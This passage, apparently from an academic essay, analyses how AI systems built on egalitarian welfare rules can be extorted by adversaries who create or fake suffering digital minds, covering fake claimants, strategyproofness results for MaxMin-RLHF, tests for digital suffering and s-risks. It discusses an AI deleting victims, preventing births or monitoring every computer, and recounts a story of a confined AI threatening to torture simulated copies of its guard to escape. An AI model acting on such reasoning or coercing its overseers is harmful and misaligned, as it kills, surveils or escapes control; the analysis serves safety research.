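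Because Subramanian leaves out lives below zero, his result also shows that a manufactured stakeholder need not suffer. Suppose D would be at 10 if the AI refused and 25 if it conceded, and conceding would again lower A, B and C to 40, 30 and 20. Conceding would raise the minimum from 10 to 20, so the AI would concede even though D's life would be worth living if it refused.

### Asking who is wronged

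Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, ask which of the available options wrong nobody, rather than ranking populations. On their view, people who never exist cannot be wronged, and existing with a benefit of zero is as good for a person as not existing.

Their procedure starts with the efficient options, those that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off, even after people swap places. The most equal of these is just. Any option that leaves someone who exists in it worse off than they would be under the just option is unjust. The procedure then repeats with the remaining options. Suppose one option gives two people 2 each, and another replaces the first person with a third, giving the second person 3 and the third 1. The equal option is just. The other is also just, because the second person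 does better in it and the third would not otherwise exist.

On this view, an AI may allow the birth of a fourth person with a welfare level of 45, or decline to bring it about. It may not create a person at −10 for no benefit, because that person would be better off never existing. This view fits common opinion about births better than Bossert's rule does.

### Before the victim exists and while it suffers

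Suppose the adversary has created nothing yet but will create D at −10 unless the AI concedes. If the AI refuses, there will be four people at 80, 60, 50 and −10. If it concedes, there will be three at 40, 30 and 20. The table gives the figure that each rule compares first, with a critical level of 20 and the weights from the example above. The last column assumes that D stops counting when the AI deletes it.

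| Rule | D not yet created: refuse / concede | D suffering: refuse / concede | D deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bossert's maximin | −10 / 20 | −10 / 0 | 50 |
| Critical-level leximin | −10 / 20 | −10 / 0 | 20 |
| Zuber's rule | −10 / 35 | −10 / 0 | 87.5 |

Under all three, the AI should concede both before and after D exists. A credible plan to create D therefore works as well as creating it, and saves the adversary the expense. Arrhenius's leximin gives the same result as Bossert's maximin in each of these comparisons because none is a tie.

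Tungodden and Vallentyne's approach leads to the same conclusion. Conceding gives the more equal outcome at both moments, and refusing wrongs D by leaving D worse off than conceding would. They also consider giving some priority to people who will exist whatever happens, which Vallentyne is inclined to accept and Tungodden to reject. Even the strongest version they discuss would not protect A, B and C here. It protects existing people only if anyone who exists solely under the option those people prefer is as well off there as possible, and D, at −10, would be better off never existing.

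This verdict depends on their assumption that only the distribution of benefits determines how just an option is, so it makes no difference that the adversary, not the AI, would do the harm.

### Switching the victim off

If D no longer counts once deleted, the AI can end the extortion without conceding by killing D, the hostage. Deleting D raises the minimum from −10 to 50, leaves A, B and C unaffected, and is better than conceding under every rule in the table.

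Under Bossert's maximin, the AI would delete D even if it could raise D to 30 without making anyone else worse off, because deletion raises the minimum to 50. It would then delete C to raise the minimum to 60, and B to raise it to 80, so an objective that designers chose to protect the worst-off would put them in the most danger. Under Zuber's rule with the same weights, the AI would delete C, because A and B alone score 90 and all three score 87.5, but it would then spare B. An AI using critical-level leximin would delete only people below 20.

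A designer could try to avoid this by leaving some pairs of populations of different sizes unranked. Bossert and colleagues develop this idea for utilitarian rules, partly because some people in one population have no counterparts in the other. Under their proposal, a population counts as at least as good as one of a different size only if its total welfare above the critical level exceeds the other's by some threshold. Suppose the critical level is 20 and the threshold is 50. A, B and C then total 130 above the critical level, and adding D at −10 lowers the total to 100. This gap of 30 is below the threshold, so deleting D does not count as an improvement.

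A maximin AI with a similar gap in its ranking would have no reason to delete D. It would still concede, because refusing and conceding involve the same four individuals. The gap would have to cover changes of identity as well as number. Otherwise the AI could delete D and replace it with a contented program at 60. Ordinary maximin would rank this as an improvement, since there would still be four individuals and the minimum would rise to 50.

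An adversary who expected the AI to delete D would hide it or keep backups. Suppose ten copies of D are running in different places, each at −10, and the AI has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding all ten is about 35%. Under plain maximin, deleting only nine does not help, because the last copy keeps the minimum at −10. An inactive backup does not suffer, but the adversary can restart it after each deletion, so a single copy beyond the AI's reach is enough to preserve the adversary's leverage.

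### Counting whole lives

The case for deletion relies on measuring welfare at a moment and ignoring minds once they are deleted. Most of the theories above do neither. Tungodden and Vallentyne count anyone who existed in the past, exists now or will exist under the option being assessed. Asheim and Zuber prefer to count people who are alive now or will exist later, and they measure lifetime welfare. D is alive when the AI decides whether to delete it, so under either definition its whole life counts whichever option the AI chooses.

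Suppose D's suffering so far amounts to −4 and will reach −10 if the torment continues. If the AI concedes, the adversary will give D enough good experiences to bring its whole life up to 0.

| Option | A | B | C | D, whole life | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and leave D running | 80 | 60 | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Delete D now | 80 | 60 | 50 | −4 | −4 |
| Concede | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

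Deleting D is better than leaving it to suffer, but conceding is now best. The adversary keeps its leverage because it can compensate D for what it has done. If the adversary offered only to stop the torment, D's life would end at −4 under both deletion and concession. Plain maximin would rank the two equally, and leximin would rank deletion higher because C would have 50 instead of 20. Killing C to raise the average or the minimum also no longer makes sense, since C's life would still count and would be shorter.

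For Tungodden and Vallentyne, the answer depends on how equality is measured, and they don't choose a measure. The gap between the best-off and worst-off is 84 points under deletion and 40 under concession, so by that measure conceding is just and deletion wrongs D. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, is about 0.35 under deletion and 0.36 under concession, so by that measure deletion is just and conceding wrongs A, B and C.

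Counting whole lives can even make a dead victim useful to the adversary. The adversary could offer to restore D from a backup and give it a good life in return for the same concession. If the restored program would be the same individual, an AI that counted everyone who had ever lived would accept, because D's life would otherwise stay at −4. Under Asheim and Zuber's definition, the AI would decline, because D would no longer be on the list and restoring it would lower the minimum from 50 to 0.

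Including the dead also makes a plain maximin AI as indifferent as it would be if D were beyond help, unless a life worse than the worst past life is at stake, because nothing can improve that past life. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, use an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead, which requires that how well the dead fared should not affect a choice that makes no difference to them. Leximin can satisfy it, because lives that are the same under both options cancel out. In their 1996 paper, Blackorby and colleagues combine the axiom with Hammond Equity to characterise critical-level leximin. Hammond Equity favours any change that narrows the gap between two people by raising the worse-off and lowering the better-off, however large the gain or loss.

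### Preventing births and policing computers

Counting whole lives removes the motive to kill, but it leaves a motive to prevent births. Under Bossert's maximin, the birth of anyone who will fare worse than everyone now alive makes the outcome worse. In a large population, this is almost certain to be true of some newborn child, so an AI that followed the rule would have a reason to prevent births in general.

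Zuber reaches a similar result in a model of two generations that share a natural resource. The present generation decides how much to use and how many successors to have. If population size has no weight of its own, the egalitarian rule always recommends having no successors, which Zuber calls "no population growth", because any successors would need a share of the resource and so lower the minimum. A utilitarian who maximised average welfare might want successors if productivity grew fast enough to make them rich.

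Giving weight to population size softens this. Suppose the weight is the square root of the number of people, productivity doubles between generations, and the curvature of the utility function is 1.1, the value in Zuber's numerical example. His formulas then imply that the egalitarian rule recommends having successors only if using up the whole resource would let the present generation consume more than about 2.6 times the neutral level per head. For a utilitarian with the same weights, the threshold is about 1.9 times. But when resources are very plentiful, Zuber finds cases in which the egalitarian rule recommends slightly more people than the utilitarian one.

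Critical-level leximin creates the opposite motive. Adding a person above the critical level outweighs almost any loss to the others, so an AI that could create digital minds would keep creating them until everyone was barely above that level.

Digital minds also give the AI a reason to monitor computers, because any machine powerful enough to run a mind could be used to create one like D. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that someone will create D at −10, and that monitoring every computer would prevent it. Without monitoring, the expected minimum is 44. A maximin AI would therefore accept monitoring that reduced A, B and C to 45 each, a combined loss of 55 points. If D would be at −1,000 instead, the expected minimum without monitoring would be −55, and the AI would accept monitoring that left everybody at −50.

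This motive can arise even without a suspected adversary. The AI would face the same calculation if a researcher ran a program that might be conscious and might be miserable.

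## Misreported welfare, fake claimants and minds that really suffer

In the examples so far, the AI knows everyone's true welfare level. In practice it would have to rely on evidence, some of it from people who want something from the AI. A could pretend to be at −10 while really at 80. Somebody could add a fourth name, D, to the stakeholder list when no such mind exists. Or an adversary could build D and make it suffer.

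An AI would catch A's lie if it measured welfare accurately, and would delete the empty entry if it checked that each name belonged to a separate individual. Neither check would stop an adversary who has really created D, because everything the adversary claims about D is true. Still, economists and computer scientists have long studied lies about preferences and invented participants, and their results show how vulnerable to manipulation a rule that favours the worst-off is, even before anyone creates a mind.

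### Exaggerating one's own need

A rule for making group decisions is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF, which tunes a language model to serve its worst-served group, is not strategyproof. The proof is an example in which the model learns from the preferences of two people, called labelers, and chooses between two actions.

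Each action has two features, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. Action $a$ has 0.5 of each feature, and action $b$ has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Labeler 2 gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Labeler 1 can lie by reporting weights of 1 and −1, as if it disliked the second feature as much as it likes the first.

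| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Minimum if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1, reward implied by the lie | 0 | 0.75 |
| Minimum after the lie | 0 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, the model takes action $a$, which labeler 1 wants to avoid. After labeler 1 lies, $a$ seems to leave it with nothing, so the model takes $b$. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeler 2's falls to 0.375, which makes labeler 2 the worst-off.

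The example assumes that the algorithm learns both reward functions perfectly and that the model always takes the same action. It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the model could mix the two actions, it would respond to the lie by taking $b$ four times in seven, and labeler 1 would get about 0.64, which is less than 0.75 but still more than labeler 1 would get by reporting honestly.

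Maximising average reward has the same weakness as maximin. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single liar can manipulate a method with this objective and, in the worst case, bring the average close to zero when a much better policy was available. Under an average, a liar gains by exaggerating how strongly they prefer one option to another, whereas under maximin they have to seem worse off than everyone else if the decision goes against them.

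Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, adapt an older result that helps to explain the problem. A rule is strategyproof exactly when, for each person, it in effect picks their favourite item from a menu that depends only on what the others report. In the example, labeler 1 gets $a$ by telling the truth and $b$ by lying, so both are on its menu, but it prefers $b$. Maximin often has to give people an item other than their favourite from the menu, because its purpose is to deny people a favourite option that would hurt someone worse off.

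Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two strategyproof ways to align a model, both of which assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The first treats every decision the model will face as a separate vote and records only which side each person takes, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care. The second picks a person at random and follows their preferences. But a majority can outvote the worst-off person under the first method, and the second is no more likely to pick that person than anyone else. Elsewhere in their framework, protection for the worst-off is one of several limits on harm that a planner can impose while maximising total welfare.

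The remedy that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose has a similar drawback. For each feature, it uses the median of the labelers' weights, so someone whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by claiming a higher one. The researchers prove that labelers gain almost nothing by lying if the model can vary each feature independently and has enough data on each labeler. As the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, the method also approaches the best possible average welfare. But the median resists manipulation because it ignores how far a report is from the middle, even when the report is an honest one from someone in desperate need.

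Kleine Buening and colleagues show that without assumptions of that kind, any strategyproof method with $k$ labelers will in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best average welfare. They prove this by converting the training problem into an election and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed alternatives. The bound applies to average welfare, so it doesn't settle how well a strategyproof method could protect minimum welfare.

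### Lies that need no inside knowledge

A profitable lie might do little damage if nobody could find it. Labeler 1 needed to know what labeler 2 wanted, and real participants may not know that about each other. The economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill therefore defined a narrower class of lies, called obvious manipulations. A lie is obvious if it improves either the worst or the best result the liar could get, considering everything the others might report. A participant can find such a lie by knowing the rule, without knowing anything about the other people.

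Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, apply this idea to dividing up items that cannot be split. They prove that every mechanism, randomised or not, that always maximises egalitarian welfare (the utility of the worst-off person) is obviously manipulable. This includes leximin, because a leximin allocation also maximises the minimum utility. In their example, three people share four items.

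| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |

Person 2 must get item 3, since no other item is of any use to them. The mechanism then maximizes the minimum by giving items 1 and 2 to person 3 and item 4 to person 1, which leaves each of them with 0.1. An honest person 1 never gets less than this, whatever the others report.

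Suppose person 1 instead claims that the first three items are worth one third each and that item 4 is worthless. Person 1 would then appear to get nothing from item 4 alone, so the mechanism has to give them at least one of the other items. Their worst case triples to 0.3. With the other two people as in the table, person 3 loses an item and falls to 0.05, which halves the true minimum.

The theorem assumes that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, that each person's values add up to one, and that nobody pays anything. It also assumes that the mechanism first gives as many people as possible something they value. Requiring each person's values to add up to one helps maximin by ruling out the crudest exaggeration, in which a person claims to get almost nothing out of anything, but the mechanism is still easy to cheat.

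Under the same assumptions, Psomas and Verma found that maximising the sum of utilities is not obviously manipulable if there are three or more people and ties are broken in a suitable way. This is because a person might end up with nothing no matter what they report. Someone who knows the others' reports can still gain by lying. Maximising the product of utilities, or Nash welfare, is obviously manipulable, as is maximising the minimum.

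All these results assume that the mechanism has to rely on people's reports of what they want. A's false claim to be at −10 would not fool an AI that could measure welfare directly. A would have to actually become miserable to get that measurement, perhaps by destroying everything A owned. An adversary who creates D makes D suffer instead.

### Inventing a claimant

In a false-name attack, also called a Sybil attack, one participant gains influence by posing as several. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) traces the idea to John Douceur, who identified the problem in computer systems, and to separate work on internet auctions. The auction work showed that removing the incentive to lie does not remove the incentive to use false names. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, honest bidding is best for a bidder who has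 only one name, but a bidder can sometimes do better by splitting their bids between several names.

A mechanism is false-name-proof if nobody gains by using more than one identity. This can depend on what an identity costs. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give the example of a reward of 10 split equally among all identities. Suppose other people have three identities between them and each identity costs 0.1. A participant with one identity gets 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and one with two gets 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. The participant would do best with 14 identities, for a payoff of about 6.8. A second identity would stop being profitable only if each identity cost at least 1.5.

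Goel and Plaut (2020), in *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing*, connect identity costs to how much a planner dislikes inequality. They study markets in which the price rises faster than the quantity bought, as many water tariffs do. A household that uses a little pays little, and one that uses a lot pays disproportionately more. Their price for a bundle of goods is

$$p(x) = \left(\sum_j q_j x_j\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1$$

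where $x_j$ is the amount of good $j$, the $q_j$ are constants, and a lower $\rho$ makes the price curve more steeply. They prove that, for a wide class of buyers, the resulting market maximises

$$\left(\sum_i v_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $v_i$ is the value that buyer $i$ gets from the goods. At $\rho = 1$ this is the utilitarian sum. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity it tends to the minimum, so it is the same bridge that Arrow built, with $\rho$ in place of his $-a$.

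Such prices give buyers a reason to use false names. At $\rho = 1/2$, buying twice as much costs four times as much, so splitting a purchase between two identities halves the bill. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of each identity. When a buyer's value is proportional to the size of the bundle, the buyer pays $\rho v$ in equilibrium and keeps $(1-\rho)v$. If that surplus is no more than $\kappa$, a second identity isn't worth creating. If it is larger, each additional identity brings the same net gain, so the buyer wants to create them without limit and the market has no equilibrium.

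If a buyer's bundle is worth 10 and $\rho = 1/2$, each identity brings a surplus of 5. The buyer uses only their real name if an identity costs 6, but gains 1 from each new name if it costs 4. Goel and Plaut suggest that a planner who cares about equality should estimate the cost of an identity, then make $\rho$ as low as possible without making fake identities profitable. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the identity cost has to approach the full value of the bundle to deter them.

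Goel and Plaut prove this result only for $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and they show that for negative $\rho$ there are cases in which no price produces the outcome the planner wants. The result therefore does not establish that, as $\rho$ falls further toward maximin, no identity cost would ever be high enough.

Their two-person example shows why. One person values water at 1 per litre, another values it at 2, and they have one litre to share. Maximin gives the first person two thirds of a litre and the second one third, so each gets a value of two thirds. The first person will choose the larger bundle only if the extra third of a litre costs at most one third. But that extra water is worth two thirds to the second person, who would then want the larger bundle too. No prices lead both people to choose their maximin shares, so at the maximin limit there is no market in which to count false names.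 Buyers also use false names to cut their bills, not to claim that somebody is in need.

Suppose a maximin AI cannot tell an empty name from a real individual, and its concession is worth $V$ to the adversary. In the example with A, B, C and D, one name reported at −10 is enough to win the concession, so an identity cost deters the adversary only if it exceeds $V$. A total utilitarian AI would concede only if there were at least 11 such names, so a cost above $V/11$ per name would deter the adversary. With eight billion people in the same proportions, the adversary would need about 27 billion names to move the total utilitarian AI, and a fee of one cent per name would come to $270 million. This comparison holds only if the AI limits how low the reported welfare of each name can be, because one name at −1,000 adds as much to a sum as a hundred at −10.

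Identity checks protect a maximin AI from fake claimants better than fees do. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna list unique identifiers, reputation systems, and schemes that tie influence to computing power or wealth, noting that none is foolproof. They also study mechanisms that shrink the total reward as more participants appear, so that extra names bring no gain. An AI that looks after the worst-off would then give people less whenever anyone joined the list, including an ordinary child.

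### False names that act for themselves

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also consider participants who can commit their extra identities to act independently, each with its own preferences. They show that such commitments can defeat mechanisms that ordinary false names cannot. One of their examples is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

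Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus total output. Each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm registers a second name but still runs both, it gains nothing, because its best total output is unchanged. If it instead sets up a second unit that pursues its own profit, three competitors each produce 1/4 and earn 1/16. The firm collects the profits of two of them, so it earns 1/8 instead of 1/9. Splitting raises its profit only because the new unit is independent, so a check on whether each competitor made its own decisions would find nothing wrong.

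These units need no feelings, and in their paper the commitments come from programs such as smart contracts, which carry out their terms automatically. But D has the same structure. It has its own interests, would report them truthfully, and is not an alias for anyone else. An identity check could find nothing against D except who made it and why, which does not affect how much D suffers. An AI that wanted to resist the adversary could still ask whether D really suffers.

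### Telling a suffering mind from an imitation

Behaviour is the easiest evidence for an adversary to supply. D could scream, plead or describe its pain in detail. But language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about pain, so a model could describe agony convincingly whether or not it felt any. An adversary could also script D's behaviour. Silence wouldn't show that D felt nothing, since people can suffer without showing it.

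Looking inside the program helps only if the AI knows what to look for. Theories of consciousness range from panpsychism, the view that even electrons have experiences, to illusionism, the view that human consciousness is a kind of illusion. Some theories tie experience to biology, and if they are right, no program on an ordinary computer could suffer.

Access Monitor Prevent, a strategy for preventing digital suffering, is meant to work without an agreed theory. It would let developers create an advanced digital system only if it passed a test of "functional connectedness". A system passes if a series of small changes, each preserving the detailed organisation that determines behaviour, could turn a normally functioning human into it. The changes need only be possible under the laws of nature.

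The case for the test comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. Imagine that surgeons replace your neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, while you look at a red apple. Suppose you would see green once all the neurons had been replaced. Your experience must have changed somewhere along the way, so the surgeons could switch back and forth between two neighbouring stages and make the apple look red, then green, then red again. Because the chips do the same job as the neurons, you would keep reporting a red apple. It seems implausible that a rational person could fail to notice such a change, so you would probably still see red with a silicon brain. The same reasoning should apply to pain if it works for colour.

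Once a system has passed, developers would monitor its internal states and keep it out of any that correspond to suffering in humans. An adversary would ignore these rules, but the AI could still apply the test to D. If D passed, anyone who accepts Chalmers's argument would have strong evidence that D can suffer. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology could reply that a half-silicon patient's calm reports no longer show what the patient experiences.

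Failing the test would show much less, because a mind quite unlike a human one might also suffer. The strategy's supporters accept that their test would exclude many possible minds, and they think it is best suited to whole brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If that became possible, an adversary who wanted the AI to believe in D would have good reason to do it, since an emulated human's suffering would be harder to deny than that of any other digital mind.

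The AI also needs access to the program. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. An adversary could run D this way on a rented machine, and anyone who inspected the machine could not tell whether the computation contained a suffering mind, a contented one or no mind at all. Hiding a whole mind would be expensive because the method is far slower than ordinary computing, but the adversary would need to hide only one.

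The AI might treat secrecy as evidence that people are hiding something bad, since those running something harmless could prove it. The least objectionable of those who still refuse would then have a reason to come forward, and so on until only the worst stay hidden. But people also encrypt computations for privacy or protection, and any minds inside may not have chosen to be hidden. An AI that destroyed every computation it couldn't read might kill minds that were living well.

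By contrast, an extortionist who has really created D wants the AI to believe it, so a refusal to let the AI look suggests a bluff. The adversary could try to prove cryptographically that a particular program is running, without revealing the keys. Such a proof would show what the computer was doing, but not whether it felt like anything to be that program.

Encryption might not even stop the AI from relieving D's distress. Many homomorphic schemes let anyone with the encrypted data and the public keys apply further operations to that data. If the AI got hold of the machine and knew how D's program was laid out, it could add a step that finds and removes distress, without reading the result. This would relieve that copy of D but not copies running elsewhere.

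### Acting on a doubtful claim

Since the AI may never be certain, much depends on how it handles doubt. Let $r$ be the probability that D is real and suffers as the adversary claims. If D is real, the minimum is −10 when the AI refuses and 0 when it concedes. If D is fake, only A, B and C count, so the minimum is 50 when the AI refuses and 20 when it concedes. The expected minimums are

$$\text{refuse: } 50(1-r) - 10r = 50 - 60r, \qquad \text{concede: } 20(1-r) + 0r = 20 - 20r$$

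| Probability that D is real | Refuse | Concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | −4 | 2 |

An AI that maximises the expected minimum concedes only if $r$ is above 0.75, which is considerable protection. The chance that D is real cannot be higher than the chance that any digital mind exists, and the median estimate of the latter in Caviola and Saad's survey stays below 0.75 even for 2100. An AI that started from that estimate would refuse unless it had evidence about D in particular.

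Doubt about the adversary's promise now matters too. When the AI was sure that D existed, it would concede for even a one in a hundred chance of the promised relief. If D might be fake, conceding risks lowering the minimum by 30 points for no benefit, and at those odds of relief the AI would refuse unless $r$ was above about 0.997.

The adversary can respond by claiming that D is worse off. If D would be at $-L$ when the AI refuses and at 0 when it concedes, the AI concedes once

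$$r > \frac{30}{30 + L}$$

At −10 the threshold is 0.75, at −100 it is about 0.23, and at −1,000 it is about 0.03. An AI that thought there was a one in five chance that D was real would concede if D was below −120. The AI should find more extreme claims less likely, but it is safe only if the probability it assigns to them falls at least as fast as the threshold. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that it can outweigh almost any amount of disbelief. A known floor on welfare would limit how much suffering the adversary could credibly claim.

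An AI that judges each option by its worst possible result has no such threshold. Refusing might leave the minimum at −10, while conceding can leave it no lower than 0, so the AI concedes at any $r$ above zero. An adversary can therefore succeed by bluffing, without a digital mind or even a good imitation of one, as long as the AI cannot completely rule out that the claim is true.

This assumes that the AI is sure the adversary will keep its promise. If the adversary might take the concession and leave D to suffer, the worst result is −10 either way, and the AI no longer has a reason to concede. If it breaks the tie by leximin, it will refuse, because refusing leaves C with 50 instead of 20. An AI that judges by the worst case is therefore hard to persuade with a promise it doubts, even though it is easy to fool about whether D exists.

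A designer could also lose the protection of the 0.75 threshold less visibly, by changing the order of the calculation. The calculation above finds the minimum welfare in each possible situation and then averages. The designer could instead average each individual's welfare first and then take the minimum, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in the MaxMin-RLHF objective. If not existing counts as zero, D's expected welfare is $-10r$ when the AI refuses and 0 when it concedes. Everyone else's expected welfare is above zero in both cases, so the AI concedes at any $r$ above zero, even though it is maximising an expectation and not preparing for the worst.

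A test of whether D is real would help an AI that averages the minimums. Suppose the AI starts with $r$ at 0.2 and uses a test that real victims pass 90% of the time and imitations 10% of the time. If D passes, $r$ rises to about 0.69, which is still too low for the AI to concede when D is at −10. Passing a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first would raise $r$ to about 0.95. But an adversary who knew how the tests worked could design an imitation to pass them. If imitations passed as often as real victims, the AI would learn nothing and $r$ would stay at 0.2.

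If the AI believes anyone, an adversary can fake D, and nobody suffers except A, B and C. Better tests would stop more bluffs, but if the AI concedes only to victims who pass a reliable test, an adversary who still wants the concession has to create a mind that really suffers and let the AI see it.

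## Threats to create suffering, and why they count as a suffering risk

An adversary who has created D offers the AI relief for D in exchange for a concession. A doctor who charges for treatment also offers relief in exchange for something, but people don't usually call that extortion. In both cases the sufferer will be better off if the offer is accepted, so to tell the offers apart, one has to know why the sufferer is suffering.

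### Telling a threat from a trade

An offer to withhold a harm can be either a trade or extortion, depending on why the person would cause the harm. Suppose you ask a noisy neighbour to turn down his music, and he wants $10 to do it. He is extorting you if he plays it loud because people pay him to stop, but not if he simply loves loud music. In both cases he is offering to withhold a harm, and you must choose between noise and a quiet evening that costs $10.

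If no deal were possible, for example because he knew you had no money, the music lover would still play, but the extortionist would not. An offer is a trade if refusing it leaves you where you would have been with no deal possible, and a threat if refusing leaves you worse off. In the example with A, B, C and D, the adversary would not have created D if the AI had been unable to respond, and the minimum would have stayed at 50. With the threat, the minimum is −10 if the AI refuses and 0 if it concedes, so the AI is worse off either way.

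You can't tell from the wording of an offer what would have happened without it. Someone who could make you 1,000 paperclips and offers to make 100 might be doing you a favour or threatening to hold back 900. "No deal possible" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI can't respond or that it doesn't care about suffering. Suppose an adversary hates the AI, torments D purely to frustrate it, and offers to stop in exchange for something. The offer is a trade on the first reading, since the adversary would torment D even if the AI couldn't respond, but a threat on the second, since the adversary would leave D alone if the AI didn't care about suffering.

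A mind that suffers as a by-product of profitable work is easier to classify, though no easier to deal with. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, repeat Nick Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy digital workers might be the most productive. Suppose D is such a worker, at −10, and the company would run D whether or not any AI objected. Its offer to stop for a payment is then a trade rather than a threat, but the terms may be terrible. A maximin AI would accept any price that left A, B and C above −10, so the company could charge far more than the profit it lost. Refusing all threats would not protect the AI from this.

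An offer can also be part trade and part threat. If D's work is most profitable with D at −4, and the company keeps D at −10 only because a more miserable worker fetches a higher price, then the company is demanding ransom for the rise from −10 to −4. Only the rise from −4 to 0 is a trade.

A maximin AI's concern for the worst-off can be exploited even without a threat to create suffering. Suppose aliens are about to buy cobalt from Earth and pay in niobium. Billions of cloned humans work in their mines and are treated decently, and the aliens offer to give them ice cream if Earth sends the cobalt for nothing. The clones will be no worse off if Earth refuses, so this is a trade rather than a threat, though the aliens are using human concern for the clones to avoid paying. A maximin AI would agree if the clones were the worst-off and everyone on Earth would still be better off than the clones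 after giving the cobalt away.

When a mind already exists before anyone makes a demand, whether the demand looks like a threat depends on the moment one considers. Tormenting D uses computing time, so an adversary with no hope of a deal would normally stop. But it might have built D on a sealed machine that runs by itself and takes effort to open. If a deal became impossible today, D would go on suffering, so opening the machine in exchange for a deal would look like a service. To recognize the threat, one has to ask whether the adversary would have built D if no deal had ever been possible.

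An adversary could make the decisive choice even earlier. It could alter itself to enjoy tormenting minds, so that it would torment them with or without a deal, and then offer to give up that pleasure for a price. The enjoyment would be real, but the adversary would have acquired it to make money. To apply the test properly, the AI would need to know the whole history of the adversary's choices. An adversary who knew about the test could hide that history by giving D a job that earned a few cents a day.

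### Three thought experiments

Contributors to online forums on AI and decision theory have explored such threats mostly through stories. In one from 2010, an AI confined to a computer threatens to create and torture millions of conscious copies of its human guard unless the guard releases it. Each copy would have the guard's memories and present experiences, so the guard has reason both to pity the copies and to fear being one. Only the pity is relevant to a maximin AI. The AI in the story can make its threat without access to anyone the guard already cares about, because it can create its own hostages.

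One contributor replied that such threats put a friendly AI, meaning one that cares about people, at a disadvantage. An adversary can extort it by threatening to torture simulated people, but cannot do the same to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Others objected that the adversary could threaten to melt the maximiser's paperclips. But making a paperclip and then melting it doesn't change the count, so the adversary would have to seize paperclips the maximiser already had, whereas the maximiser can torture simulations on its own territory. This difference depends on the maximiser's exact goal, because one that counted a bent paperclip as worse than none would be just as exposed as the friendly AI.

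In a story from 2011, aliens threaten the whole of humanity. They are small black spheres, so fragile that one crumbles in a general's hand, and they could not win a fight. But they are running a trillion simulated copies of some people whose brain scans they intercepted, and will torture the copies until humanity sends its ten billion citizens to death camps. The general's assistant calculates that surrender would maximise total utility, and the general fires him. On the assistant's reasoning, the aliens can wipe out humanity by using a hundred victims for every citizen. Against a maximin AI they would need only one victim in total, provided that its life was worse than that of any citizen who died in the camps.

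The assistant ends up with a therapist who offers him a procedure to change his preferences so that simulations no longer trouble him. Several readers thought this was the wrong lesson. The absurd surrender follows from two assumptions, that simulated people matter and that one should give in to extortion, and the story gives no reason to drop the first instead of the second. Another reader pointed out that simulation is not essential, because the aliens could kidnap nine tenths of humanity and blackmail the remaining tenth. But that would require a real invasion, whereas the spheres only have to run computations.

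In a later story, set in 2029, the hostage is a stolen brain upload. Hackers leak the upload of a software tycoon's son, and a foreign army obtains a copy. Its officers want the key to a back door in the tycoon's surveillance software. He refuses at first, because surrendering the key would lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths and his son would suffer for only a few hours. The officers then reveal that they have been measuring every simulated neuron and training an environment to make the son as miserable as possible. They plan to run it for trillions of subjective hours, or millions of lifetimes. They let the father read the machine's code to check that it will stop when he gives them the key. He has begun to type when a hidden safeguard, built in by the company that made the upload, starts to destroy the copy.

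These officers did not need to know how to create a mind, and they could answer the father's doubts about both the victim and the promise. He held out while the suffering was brief because he weighed it against other people's lives. A maximin AI in his place would have given up the key at the first demand if a few hours of torture were enough to make the son worse off than anyone who would die as a result.

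### Where threats fit among suffering risks

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. A single D at −10 would fall far short of that scale. But they cite an estimate that a single star might support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a trillion of those minds were a hostage, there would be ten trillion victims, more than a thousand for each person now alive. By their definition, this could be an astronomical suffering outcome even if all the other minds were happy.

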